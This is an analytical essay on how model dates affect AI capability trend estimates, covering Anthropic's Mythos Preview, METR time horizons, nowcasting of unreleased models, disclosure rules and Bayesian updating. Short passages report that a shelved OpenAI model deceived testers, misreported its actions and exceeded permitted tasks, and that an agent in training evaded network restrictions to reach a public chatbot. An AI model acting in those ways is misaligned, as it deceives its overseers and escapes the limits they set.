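The scores are a bigger problem than the dates. The commenter who did the conversion had never published the method, partly because SWE-bench Verified seemed to top out well below 100%, and without a known ceiling the long horizons "could really be anything". Another commenter pointed out that Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 but scored no higher on this benchmark. The conversion also put Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, at 11 hours. METR later measured 3 hours 6 minutes on the early version.

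### Moving Mythos Preview along the axis

The AECI is better for testing how much the date matters because it combines many benchmarks. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is a lead of 5.1 months at that slope.

In the table below, the dates change but the scores stay the same. The slope ratio in the last column assumes that the new trend line starts from the old one at the date of Opus 4.6 and passes through Mythos Preview.

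| Date for Mythos Preview | Dates for the earlier models | Points above the line | Time lead | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, announcement | Release | 5.8 | 5.1 months | 3.6 |
| 9 June, Fable 5's release | Release | 3.5 | 3.0 months | 1.7 |
| 24 February, first internal use | Release | 7.4 | 6.5 months | 11.4 |
| 24 February | 23 days before release | 6.5 | 5.7 months | 5.2 |
| 24 February | 42 days before release | 5.8 | 5.1 months | 3.6 |

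Using the June date removes about 2.3 points, or 40%, of Mythos Preview's height above the line. That is the fairest comparison of what the public could use, since every other model on the line has a release date. Mythos Preview is still three months ahead of the old trend, and would fall on it only if dated to about 10 September.

Dating only Mythos Preview by internal use makes the jump look larger and repeats the mistake in the 24-day estimate, which also dated Mythos Preview at an earlier stage than the model before it. Anthropic's staff must also have used the earlier models before their release. If they had those models 42 days early, as with Mythos Preview, the whole trend line shifts 42 days earlier and the lead does not change. The rows for 24 February also overstate the lead because they pair the final model's score with the date of an early version.

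The slope ratio is much more sensitive to the date than the time lead is. Across the dates in the table, the lead varies by a factor of about two and the ratio by a factor of more than six. The lead changes by one month for every month the date moves, but the ratio has the small number of days since Opus 4.6 in its denominator. A ratio from a break just before the newest model is therefore of little use unless the dates are accurate to within days.

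To compare what Anthropic could build at different times, the right date for each model is the day Anthropic finished its weights. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview earlier in its development than other models, because it wasn't planning a general release and could skip some testing and work on safeguards. In that case, the 5.1 months is too high. But in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi suspects that Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than usual, which would make the 5.1 months too low.

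Mismatched dates can't account for most of Mythos Preview's jump on Anthropic's own index. Assuming the earlier models had the 23-day lag suggested by Opus 4.5's label, the lead shrinks to about 4.4 months if Anthropic finished Mythos Preview on the day it announced it, and grows to about 5.7 months if it finished on 24 February. Longer lags for the oldest models would also change the slope of the trend line.

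The choice of benchmarks might account for more of it. Anthropic called this its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight. The slope of the old trend also changed between two system cards published nine days apart, from 15.7 points a year to 13.6. At the steeper slope, 5.8 points would be a lead of 4.4 months.

### Why "at least 16 hours" settles nothing

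METR's measurement should be a useful check, because METR is independent of Anthropic and uses its own tasks. METR estimated that the early version had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

A model exactly on trend would have given METR roughly the result it reported. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and 61 days of growth at a four-month doubling time would raise that to 17 hours. But the AECI lead of about five months would imply a horizon of 41 hours on 7 April, which is also inside the interval.

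The on-trend horizon is about 13 hours on 24 February and 24 hours on 9 June, both well within the interval, so changing the date doesn't help. The starting point is also uncertain, since Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR gave the figure as "at least 16 hours" because it has few tasks that long. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes METR's explanation that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer by its estimates, so it stopped highlighting exact figures above that length. A chart that plots the figure as 16 hours will tend to place the model too low.

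The result counts against the most extreme forecasts. Before METR published, the same blogger had used the AECI jump to estimate a 50% horizon of 87 hours, which is above the top of METR's interval. However, the final model may have been better than the version METR tested.

The 80% horizon is more informative because it depends on shorter tasks, of which METR has more. It was 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 3 hours 6 minutes for the early Mythos Preview, an increase of 1.4 doublings (the blogger counts 1.6). The blogger reads METR's chart as showing that this horizon doubles every three to four months, which would make the increase equal to 4.2 to 5.6 months of progress.

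The early version of Claude Mythos Preview was between 2.2 and 3.6 months ahead of a trend through Opus 4.6 if it is dated 7 April, and between 3.6 and 5.0 months ahead if it is dated 24 February. Either way, METR's better-measured figure is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model was above trend, though this compares only two models, each with a wide error range.

### The early version and the April version

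METR tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners never received. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from the much stronger "April" version that went to Project Glasswing. Both versions have the same name, as the December and April versions of o3 did, and people comparing Mythos Preview with other models often didn't realise they were using results from different versions.

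Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified form of its usual method. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 on these tests. Sceptics who said the two models were about equal were therefore right about the early version, but Epoch thinks they were also misled by benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

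OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, about two weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. If GPT-5.5 came out at the same time, the old cyber trend would have needed about three and a half months to get from the early version's level to the April version's. Anthropic made the same gain in at most six weeks if the early version dates from 24 February or later. The intervals are wide. The difference was probably smaller in other areas, because Mythos Preview improved most in cybersecurity.

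Anthropic also describes an outside partner's test in which an early snapshot rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to work out and test what the model found. The partner had little time for the experiments, so the result is a lower bound.

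The two versions need separate points on a trend plot. METR measured the time horizon of weights that existed by March at the latest, while the AECI score comes from weights that may be several weeks newer. Plotting METR's result at 7 April slightly understates how capable the early version was for its date, and treating that result as a measurement of the released version understates the released version's capability.

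### Opus 4.7 and the old trend

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 and rival models on several important benchmarks, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the new model was weaker than the one it was holding back.

On the AECI, Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the old line, a lead of less than a month and within the usual error. This comparison is useful because Opus 4.7 has a release date, like the models that define the line, so it needs no adjustment.

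Anthropic's ordinary series of models therefore kept its old pace through April. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi takes this to mean that Mythos Preview is above the trend because it is larger, and that the gap shows roughly how much the extra size added. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a leak that placed Mythos Preview in a new tier above the Opus models, and also expects the jump to be an outlier. If so, the jump was a one-time gain rather than a lasting change in the pace of progress.

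Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence on whether Mythos Preview has sped up Anthropic's research. Staff had the early version of Mythos Preview for only 51 days before Opus 4.7 came out, and they spent part of that time finishing and testing Opus 4.7. One reader suggested that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos Preview's outputs, which could have kept the weaker series on trend. No public information confirms this or rules it out.

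The choice of date also determines whether Opus 4.7 counts in the fit. If Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, neither Opus 4.7 nor Claude Opus 4.8 sets a record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, places that model between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in ability. If Mythos Preview is dated 9 June, Opus 4.7 sets a record and Opus 4.8 very probably does too. The fitted frontier then follows the old trend through the spring and jumps in June.

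This creates a bias that lasts for months. The old trend line reaches Mythos Preview's score only around 10 September. Until then, the calculation excludes any Anthropic model that stays on the old trend, because it scores below the record, but includes any model that beats Mythos Preview. A slope ratio calculated in that period can therefore include evidence that the faster pace has continued, but not evidence that it has stopped.

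### The dispute over the public index

Readers also disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was above the trend on the public ECI. Epoch had tested the model before the announcement but had not published an ECI score for it when the argument began. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale so he could plot them beside the scores of OpenAI and Google models. His chart made the jump look smaller, and some people took it to show that Mythos Preview was on trend.

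The conversion is doubtful. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* did not check Naam's analysis but notes that Naam's score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the published one, though most of the others do. The analysis also isn't an independent measurement, because both charts start from Anthropic's scores. Naam's chart and Anthropic's can both be right, because the slope of the company's line shows whether Anthropic sped up, while the slope of the industry's line shows whether the frontier did. If Anthropic's earlier models were on average three months behind the best model from any company, a model five months ahead of Anthropic's own line would be only two months ahead of the industry's.

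Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, allows a partial check with public scores. Epoch gave it 162.48 points, and Epoch's industry trend stood at about 162.0 on the day of its release, so the model was less than half a month ahead. If Anthropic had released a model with the same score on 7 April, it would have been 3.0 points above the trend, or two and a half months ahead.

Mythos Preview was older than Fable 5 and may have scored lower, so two and a half months is a rough upper guess for its lead on the public index. Most of that lead would come from the two months between the announcement and the release. Dating models by general release removes almost all of the jump from the industry's trend, but leaves a lead of about three months on Anthropic's own index.

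## What a trend of public models misses when systems stay unreleased

Claude Mythos Preview was missing from charts of public models for about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class. Other systems are never released, and when a developer holds a model back, outsiders usually can't tell whether it will be one of them. An analyst who knows how long developers usually take to release models can allow for late ones in advance, but a cancelled model will never appear on the chart.

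### Late models and the reporting triangle

Health authorities hear about illnesses days or weeks after they begin, so a chart of cases by date of first symptoms tends to drop at its right-hand edge even when the epidemic is steady. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* describes the usual way of arranging such data, a "reporting triangle" with a row for each date of illness and a column for each length of delay. The old rows are complete, but the totals for the newest rows are too low because cases with longer delays haven't been reported yet. Statisticians call an estimate of the missing entries a nowcast. The idea comes from insurance, where companies must set money aside for accidents that customers have not yet reported. *Nowcast-It* traces its version to a 1986 actuarial method that statisticians later applied to HIV/AIDS.

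The same table works for AI models if each row is the month in which training ended and the delay is the release lag. Suppose developers finish eight models every month. They release two of them in the same month, four a month later and two after two months. At the end of June, an outsider would see this:

| Training ended in | Released the same month | One month later | Two months later | Public by the end of June | Usual share public by then | Corrected total |
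|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| May | 2 | 4 | Not yet | 6 | 75% | 8 |
| June | 2 | Not yet | Not yet | 2 | 25% | 8 |

Output seems to fall by three-quarters in two months. Dividing each month's total by the share of models that developers have usually released by that age gives the true figure of eight models a month.

The correction depends on using the right lags. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* warns that ignoring changes in the reporting delay can severely bias the result. If developers in the example became more cautious in June and released only one of that month's eight models straight away, the analyst would still divide by 25%, get four, and mistake the caution for a halving of output. This is a problem for 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began holding models back for longer than before.

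Leaving out unreleased models also distorts estimates of the lag between the end of training and release. Among the models that are public at the end of June, the average lag is one month for those finished in April, two-thirds of a month for those finished in May, and zero for those finished in June, even though developers' release practices haven't changed. An analyst who estimated lags from recent models alone would conclude that they were shrinking, and might wrongly attribute a real acceleration in capabilities to shorter lags. The safe course is to estimate lags only from models finished longer ago than the longest plausible delay before release.

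A chart of public models by release date has no gap at the recent end, because every model on it is already out. Dating the same models by end of training creates one, because the newest part of the chart then contains only models released soon after training. If developers release their weaker models faster than their strongest ones, the trend line bends down at the end. Stopping the fit four months before the present would deal with a hold as long as the one on Mythos, but would drop a sixth of the data in a two-year window.

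None of this accounts for cancelled models. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* defines its target as the number of cases "eventually reported". That number excludes patients who are never diagnosed, and a similar estimate for AI models would exclude those that are never released.

### Which models go missing

Developers don't hold back models at random. According to Epoch AI, the leading closed companies keep their most capable models private for safety, commercial and competitive reasons. A developer may also shelve a model because it is no better than the last one.

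Withholding a disappointing model does not change a trend fitted to frontier models, because the model would not have set a record anyway. The public just sees a longer wait for the next record. In a trend fitted to all models, leaving out the failures does raise the line. Models withheld because they are too dangerous, too expensive to run for customers or too valuable to share are likely to be strong. A model that fails its safety tests can be strong too, since an agent that pushes on through obstacles may finish more work and also overstep its instructions more often. Nearly all the omissions that affect a frontier trend are therefore strong models, and leaving them out makes the public line too low.

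How unreleased systems change the trend of public models depends on what the developer does next. Suppose a developer improves by 15 ECI points a year and finishes a model every three months. It releases each model as soon as it is finished, except perhaps the one from month 6.

| What happens to the month-6 model | Pace on the chart from month 3 to the next release | Pace after that |
|---|---|---|
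| The developer releases it at once | 15 points a year | 15 |
| The developer cancels it | 15, with no new record for six months | 15 |
| The developer releases it two months late | 9 | 45 for one month, then 15 |
| It scores 3 points above the trend, the developer cancels it, and later models keep the gain | 21 for six months | 15 |

Cancelling an ordinary model does little harm to the fitted trend because the remaining points all lie on the true line. The chart still goes six months without a record and then rises by 7.5 points in one day, which will look like a stall followed by a breakthrough. A late release distorts the fit more because it puts a point off that line. The chart then shows a slowdown followed by a month at three times the real pace.

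In the last row, the developer actually improved at 27 points a year between months 3 and 6 and at 15 points a year afterwards. Dating models by release spreads the gain over six months, so the acceleration looks gentler and longer than it was. Analysts trying to explain the change of pace would look for its cause in the wrong quarter.

Epoch's early frontier includes three unreleased models because their developers published benchmark results in papers. In 2026, developers have often withheld both the model and its scores. A long series can therefore include unreleased models at its start but miss them at its end, which understates recent progress relative to early progress. The effect is modest, since leaving out the three early models raises Epoch's 2024 slope ratio only slightly.

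### The olympiad model of July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The researchers said the model was separate from GPT-5, which came out on 7 August, and that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

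The model therefore has a latest possible date, 19 July 2025, and a score on one test. That is enough to place it on a chart of olympiad results but not on a broader trend, because the ECI requires results on several benchmarks and METR needs to run its own tasks on a model. Epoch's table also lists a more recent unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated 8 May 2026, but gives no ECI score for it.

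The olympiad result allows a rough measurement of the unreleased model's lead over public ones. In late November 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a mathematics model, DeepSeekMath-V2, and reported a gold-level score on the same olympiad. The lead would be shorter if another public model reached that level sooner. It could also be longer, because OpenAI's model existed before its announcement, and because the problems and their solutions had been public since July, which makes DeepSeek's score weaker evidence of ability than OpenAI's.

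### GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Leaving out a strong model like this one lowers the trend line for public models.

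OpenAI did release the rest of Astra's generation. GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price, came out on 29 September, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. If a table lists "GPT-6.1" with a September release date, that date belongs to Sol, a cheaper model than Astra.

The public had to wait until 17 November for a new model at the top of OpenAI's range. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's new frontier model, 75 days after the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had planned to keep refining the model underlying the shelved version, so the new one may well contain much of it, but outsiders can't tell how much. They also can't attribute the whole wait to the safety decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI had paused training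 of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed. On a release-date chart, the hold and the pause appear as one gap.

If OpenAI published a score for GPT-6.1 Astra, it would add a data point dated no later than 28 September, but would probably not change the trend much. At 14 ECI points a year, a model on trend would have been about one point better than GPT-6 Astra by that day and 2.9 points better by 17 November. Both gains are smaller than Epoch's interval for one strong model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is almost 12 points wide in the spring 2026 data and almost six in the later table. The only public figure on the size of the later step, to GPT-6.2 Astra, is from another test. Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. Without a trend line for that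 benchmark, the 5.2 points don't convert into months.

### The model behind the 722 manuscripts

The third system has produced the most public evidence and is the hardest to put on a chart. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. Later that month it said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that they come from the same unnamed model as the Navier–Stokes claim.

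So the model existed in September. The phrase "less than a month of training" suggests that OpenAI was still training it then. If so, the September and October results may come from different checkpoints. Neither announcement gives the date training ended.

It is even harder to give the unreleased model a score. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, but these counts don't give a success rate of 9%. A family can hold several results and alternative proofs, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains, and the 722 are the ones that OpenAI thought significant enough to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor its prompts and that nobody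 has independently verified many of the results. OpenAI has formalised many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so at least part of the collection is better supported than the lack of independent verification suggests. But nobody can run a public model on the same 4,000 problems under the same conditions and compare.

Existing tests would not settle whether the unreleased model is ahead of public ones. OpenAI turned to open problems because its models had saturated its mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the public model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult research-style problems, so a far better model could gain at most two percentage points. The unreleased model could be months ahead of any public model and still look unremarkable on a chart of benchmark scores. OpenAI said in October that it was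 working on releasing the model and gave no date.

### How large the hidden lead is

Most private models have no scores, so the usual estimate of what the public trend misses is the trend's pace multiplied by the release lag, *b* × *L*. The lag is far less certain than the pace. Plausible values range from the 23 days suggested by Claude Opus 4.5's label to the four months for which Anthropic held Claude Mythos. Between them is the 2.5 months of foresight that Buck thinks people inside AI companies have, though he did not mean it as a release lag.

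| Lag | ECI points ahead (14 a year) | Time horizon longer by (131-day doubling) | Time horizon longer by (89-day doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 0.9 | 13% | 20% |
| 2.5 months | 2.9 | 49% | 81% |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 91% | 159% |

Epoch estimates that the pace since 2024 has been 13 to 18 points a year. Combining the extremes of the pace and the lag gives a hidden lead of 0.8 to 6 points, and nearly all of that spread comes from the lag.

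These are averages over time, and the lead at any given moment may be quite different. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 73 days apart. If it finished each one 23 days before release, its staff had a better model than the public for about a third of the time, and were then ahead by a whole model, or 2.8 points at the average pace. The lead becomes permanent only when the lag is longer than the interval between models, so that a company can always have at least one finished successor waiting. There are signs, though no proof, that OpenAI reached that state in autumn 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, while GPT-6.1 Astra was awaiting release, OpenAI was training a different internal model.

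Direct measurements of the lead are rare. The best comes from Anthropic, which scored both its strongest public model and a stronger private one, Mythos Preview, on the AECI in April 2026. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points better, or four months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. OpenAI's olympiad model gives a similar figure for one skill. I would not treat these leads as typical, because Anthropic withheld its model for being unusually capable and OpenAI announced its result because it was striking. A lead of one to three months seems a better guess for an ordinary week, with four months or somewhat more when a developer has an outstanding model it hasn't released. Reports that private models are "far more capable" than public ones, like the one from Axios, are compatible with either figure.

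Withheld models also affect comparisons between companies. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It measured the gap on each day by finding the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open model. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the gap would be six months. The best open models scored 8 points lower on average (90% interval 7 to 11), which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

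Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and partly because closed companies don't always release their best models. If closed companies were one to three months ahead of their own releases, a four-month gap between public models would mean a gap of roughly five to seven months between the best models each side had built. This adjustment is too large if open developers also hold back finished models, because it should include only the difference between the two sides' delays. There is little information on how long Chinese developers wait.

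### Whether disclosure rules would supply the dates

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't give outsiders the dates they would need to add internal models to a trend. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, which outsiders already have. Large developers must also assess the risk of catastrophe from using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Even if the state published them, quarterly reports would date the start of internal use only to within three months, which is as long as most of the lags they would help to measure.

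The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes at 10²⁵ training operations. But current models pass that threshold early in training. By Epoch's speculative estimates, GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, so Grok 4 would have reached it about 2% of the way through. The notice would therefore come nearer the start of training than the end. The Act applies to models that developers put on the EU market, and its preamble largely excludes those used purely for internal processes.

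Companies disclose somewhat more voluntarily, usually when they release the model. Anthropic gave the exact day on which its staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's disclosures have been less useful so far. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has less than a page on internal deployment, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says in the newer card that it has been using the models internally under controls similar to those for outside users, but thezvi mentions no starting date. The newer card also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first "externally released" model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

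The most precise public date for a private OpenAI model comes from an accident. On 25 September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got around its network restrictions on Sunday 20 September and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company added that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders therefore know that the model was in training on 20 September, but not its name or any of its scores.

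Late disclosure could still be useful for charts of progress. If developers published each model's end-of-training date a year after its release, competitors would probably learn little from it, and analysts could complete the reporting triangle for all but the latest year. For a cancelled model, the developer would also have to disclose that it existed and give its score on at least one test that had been run on public models, which no current law requires.

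## Telling a dating effect from a real change of pace

When a model appears well above the trend, the lead may be a dating effect, meaning that the date is wrong for the comparison. Or the model may be unusually good for its time, even though its developer is improving no faster than before. A third possibility is a regime change, a lasting change in the pace of progress. Developers don't publish most of the dates and scores that would show which explanation is right, so analysts have to judge from a doubtful date, a noisy score and whatever models come next.

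### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ mainly in how many months ahead of the old trend line they predict later models will be. If one model was misdated, the next models return to the old line. If the developer has permanently shortened its release lag, later models stay ahead of the old line by the number of months cut from the lag.

An unusual model can also produce either pattern. If its gain came from something the next models lack, such as extra size, they fall back to the old trend line. If they keep the gain, they stay ahead of the old line by a constant amount. The lead keeps growing only after a regime change. If the pace becomes *k* times as fast, each month adds *k* − 1 months to the lead.

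| What happened | Lead of the next models, by release date | Lead if every model is dated by end of training |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong date | About zero | None, even for the first model |
| The release lag shrank for good | Constant | None |
| One unusual model whose gain is lost | About zero | For that model only |
| One unusual model whose gain lasts | Constant | Constant |
| Regime change | Grows by *k* − 1 months a month | Grows by about the same amount |

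Telling a wrong date from an unusual model takes better dates, because later models' scores look the same in both cases. More models can reveal a real change of pace even if the dates stay poor, because a lag can't shrink forever. How long this takes depends on the size of the change. If the pace has doubled, the lead over the old trend grows by six months in half a year. If it has risen by 30%, the lead grows by less than two months in that time, which is about the size of the testing error for one model.

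### Updating on one model, then on a second

An example with made-up numbers shows how much each model should change an analyst's opinion. Suppose a model appears to be five months ahead of the trend, and dating and testing errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of two months. Their combined standard deviation is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 months.

The analyst starts with a 50% chance that the model is really on the old line and only looks better because of its date or its test, a 30% chance that it is a single unusual model, and a 20% chance of a regime change. The analyst needs to fix a prediction for each possibility before seeing the score. A model on the old line has a true lead of zero. The analyst assumes that an unusual model would be four months ahead, and that a regime change would have doubled the pace four months before the model came out, which also gives a four-month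 lead.

If the true lead is *m* months and the combined standard deviation is *s*, the chance of observing a five-month lead is proportional to exp(−(5 − *m*)² / 2*s*²). This expression equals 0.21 for a true lead of zero and 0.94 for a true lead of four months, so the first model favours a four-month lead over no lead by 4.5 to 1. It doesn't change the odds between an unusual model and a regime change, because both explanations predicted the same lead.

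If there has been a regime change, a second model that comes out three months later should be seven months ahead of the old trend line. If the first model was on the old line or was a one-off, the second should have no lead. A lead of one month would shift the odds by a factor of 8.9 against a regime change, while a lead of seven months would shift them by a factor of 21 in favour of one.

| | Starting probability | After a first model 5 months ahead | Then a second model 1 month ahead | Or a second model 7 months ahead |
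|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dating spread of 2 months** | | | | |
| On the old line | 50% | 18% | 26% | 2% |
| Single unusual model | 30% | 49% | 69% | 6% |
| Regime change | 20% | 33% | 5% | 91% |
| **Dating spread of 4 months** | | | | |
| On the old line | 50% | 35% | 42% | 22% |
| Single unusual model | 30% | 39% | 46% | 24% |
| Regime change | 20% | 26% | 13% | 54% |

With a dating spread of four months, the first model favours a real lead by only 1.8 to 1. The second moves the odds either 2.4 to 1 against a regime change or 3.4 to 1 in favour. The combined variance has risen from 8 to 20, and the logarithm of the odds is inversely proportional to it, so the analyst would need two and a half times as many models to reach the same confidence.

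The example leaves out the possibility that later models keep the unusual model's gain. Suppose the second model is five months ahead. The closer of the example's two predictions is seven months, so the odds move 3.7 to 1 towards a regime change. But a lasting gain of four months fits better than either prediction. An analyst who considers only a return to the old line or a faster pace from now on will tend to mistake a step like this for a regime change.

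For ordinary public models, a two-month spread in dating is probably too wide. The 13 models on Epoch AI's line for reasoning models scatter around it with a standard deviation of about one month, which includes dating errors, most testing errors and real differences between models. The scatter would be larger if Epoch's method kept models that fail to set a record. A model that its developer has held back, or one dated by a different kind of event, needs a wider spread.

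### Counting one model once

Information about a model usually comes out in stages. Outsiders heard of Claude Mythos Preview through a leak about a new tier of models, then through Anthropic's announcement and its AECI score, then through METR's measurement a month later, and finally through the release of Claude Fable 5. These four reports are not independent evidence of a real lead, because they describe closely related models and most of them share the same uncertain date. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 for each report would therefore overstate the evidence, giving odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of a real lead.

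Retesting the same model reduces the testing error but not the dating error. In the example, two independent tests that both gave a lead of five months would raise the odds from 4.5 to 1 to 7.4 to 1. No number of such tests could raise them above 20 to 1, or above 2.1 to 1 if the dating spread were four months.

Once a model's score is published, rumours about the model add nothing, but a report that narrows down its date is still useful. Anthropic's disclosure of when it first used Mythos Preview internally is an example.

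The same care applies to models that share their weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, so the pair counts as one observation. A later model that builds on an earlier one is a separate observation, but if it is as far above the old trend line as its predecessor, it is evidence that the gain has lasted, not further evidence of a faster pace.

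### Methods for uncertain dates

The simplest improvement is to plot every model as a horizontal bar from its earliest possible date to its latest, since one model's bar is informative only if the others have bars too. TecAdmin lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.2, the point where its training data ends, and 9 November as its release date. Anthropic therefore finished training the model at some point in a span of up to five months. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* adds that selected partners had been using a preview for some time before the release, so training probably did not end at the very end of that span. At 14 points a year, a five-month bar covers about six points of trend, more than most models' distance from the trend line.

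The analyst can also fit the trend twice, once with release dates and once with estimated end-of-training dates. Epoch's 13 models came out over 20.9 months and gained 14.2 points a year. If release lags shrank steadily from three months to one, the training dates would span 22.9 months and the slope would be 12.9 points a year. If the lags grew from one month to three, the slope would be 15.7. Lag changes of this size could explain an apparent 10% rise in the pace, but not a doubling.

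Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration compared curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the models up to a cutoff, measured the error over the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. Running this test with both kinds of date would show whether an accelerating curve predicts best only when models are dated by release.

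Another method is to calculate how large a dating error would have to be to make the effect disappear. For one model, this is its time lead. For a trend, it is the limit derived earlier for shrinking lags, (*k* − 1) × *W*. The analyst then compares that number with what developers have disclosed about their lags. This method needs no assumption about the spread of dating errors, but it doesn't give a probability.

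The most complete method treats the true dates as unknown and estimates them together with the trend. Climate scientists face this problem with ice cores, lake sediments and stalagmites, because they can date only some layers directly and must infer the ages of the rest. They commonly draw many possible sets of ages that agree with the dated layers, repeat the analysis for each set, and report how much the results vary. A Bayesian version estimates the ages and the past climate together, so a set of ages becomes more probable if it brings separate records into agreement. The order of the layers also narrows the possible ages, because in undisturbed deposits a deeper layer must be older.

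For AI models, the constraints are that training ends after pretraining and before the first outside use. The analyst would give each developer a plausible range of lags, draw a date for every model, pick out the frontier models again and refit the line, repeating this thousands of times. Epoch AI already does this for scores, taking its forecast range from 500 resampled versions of the ECI, each with its own fitted line. The scoring method it introduced in November 2026 would make picking out frontier models easier, because it gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

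A calculation that estimates the dates by assuming a straight trend will treat part of any real jump as dating error. In the worked example, if the model is assumed to be on the old line, the best estimate of its dating error is 2.5 of the five months, because the dating and testing spreads are equal. With a dating spread of four months, the estimate rises to four months. The calculation therefore also has to allow for a step or a change of slope, or it will remove part of the effect the analyst is looking for.

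### Anthropic's own index after April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend when it was announced. Anthropic's later system cards provide the best test of what followed. Two ordinary models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were on the old trend. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, was the first Opus model above it. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change in slope, but it called the evidence inconclusive.

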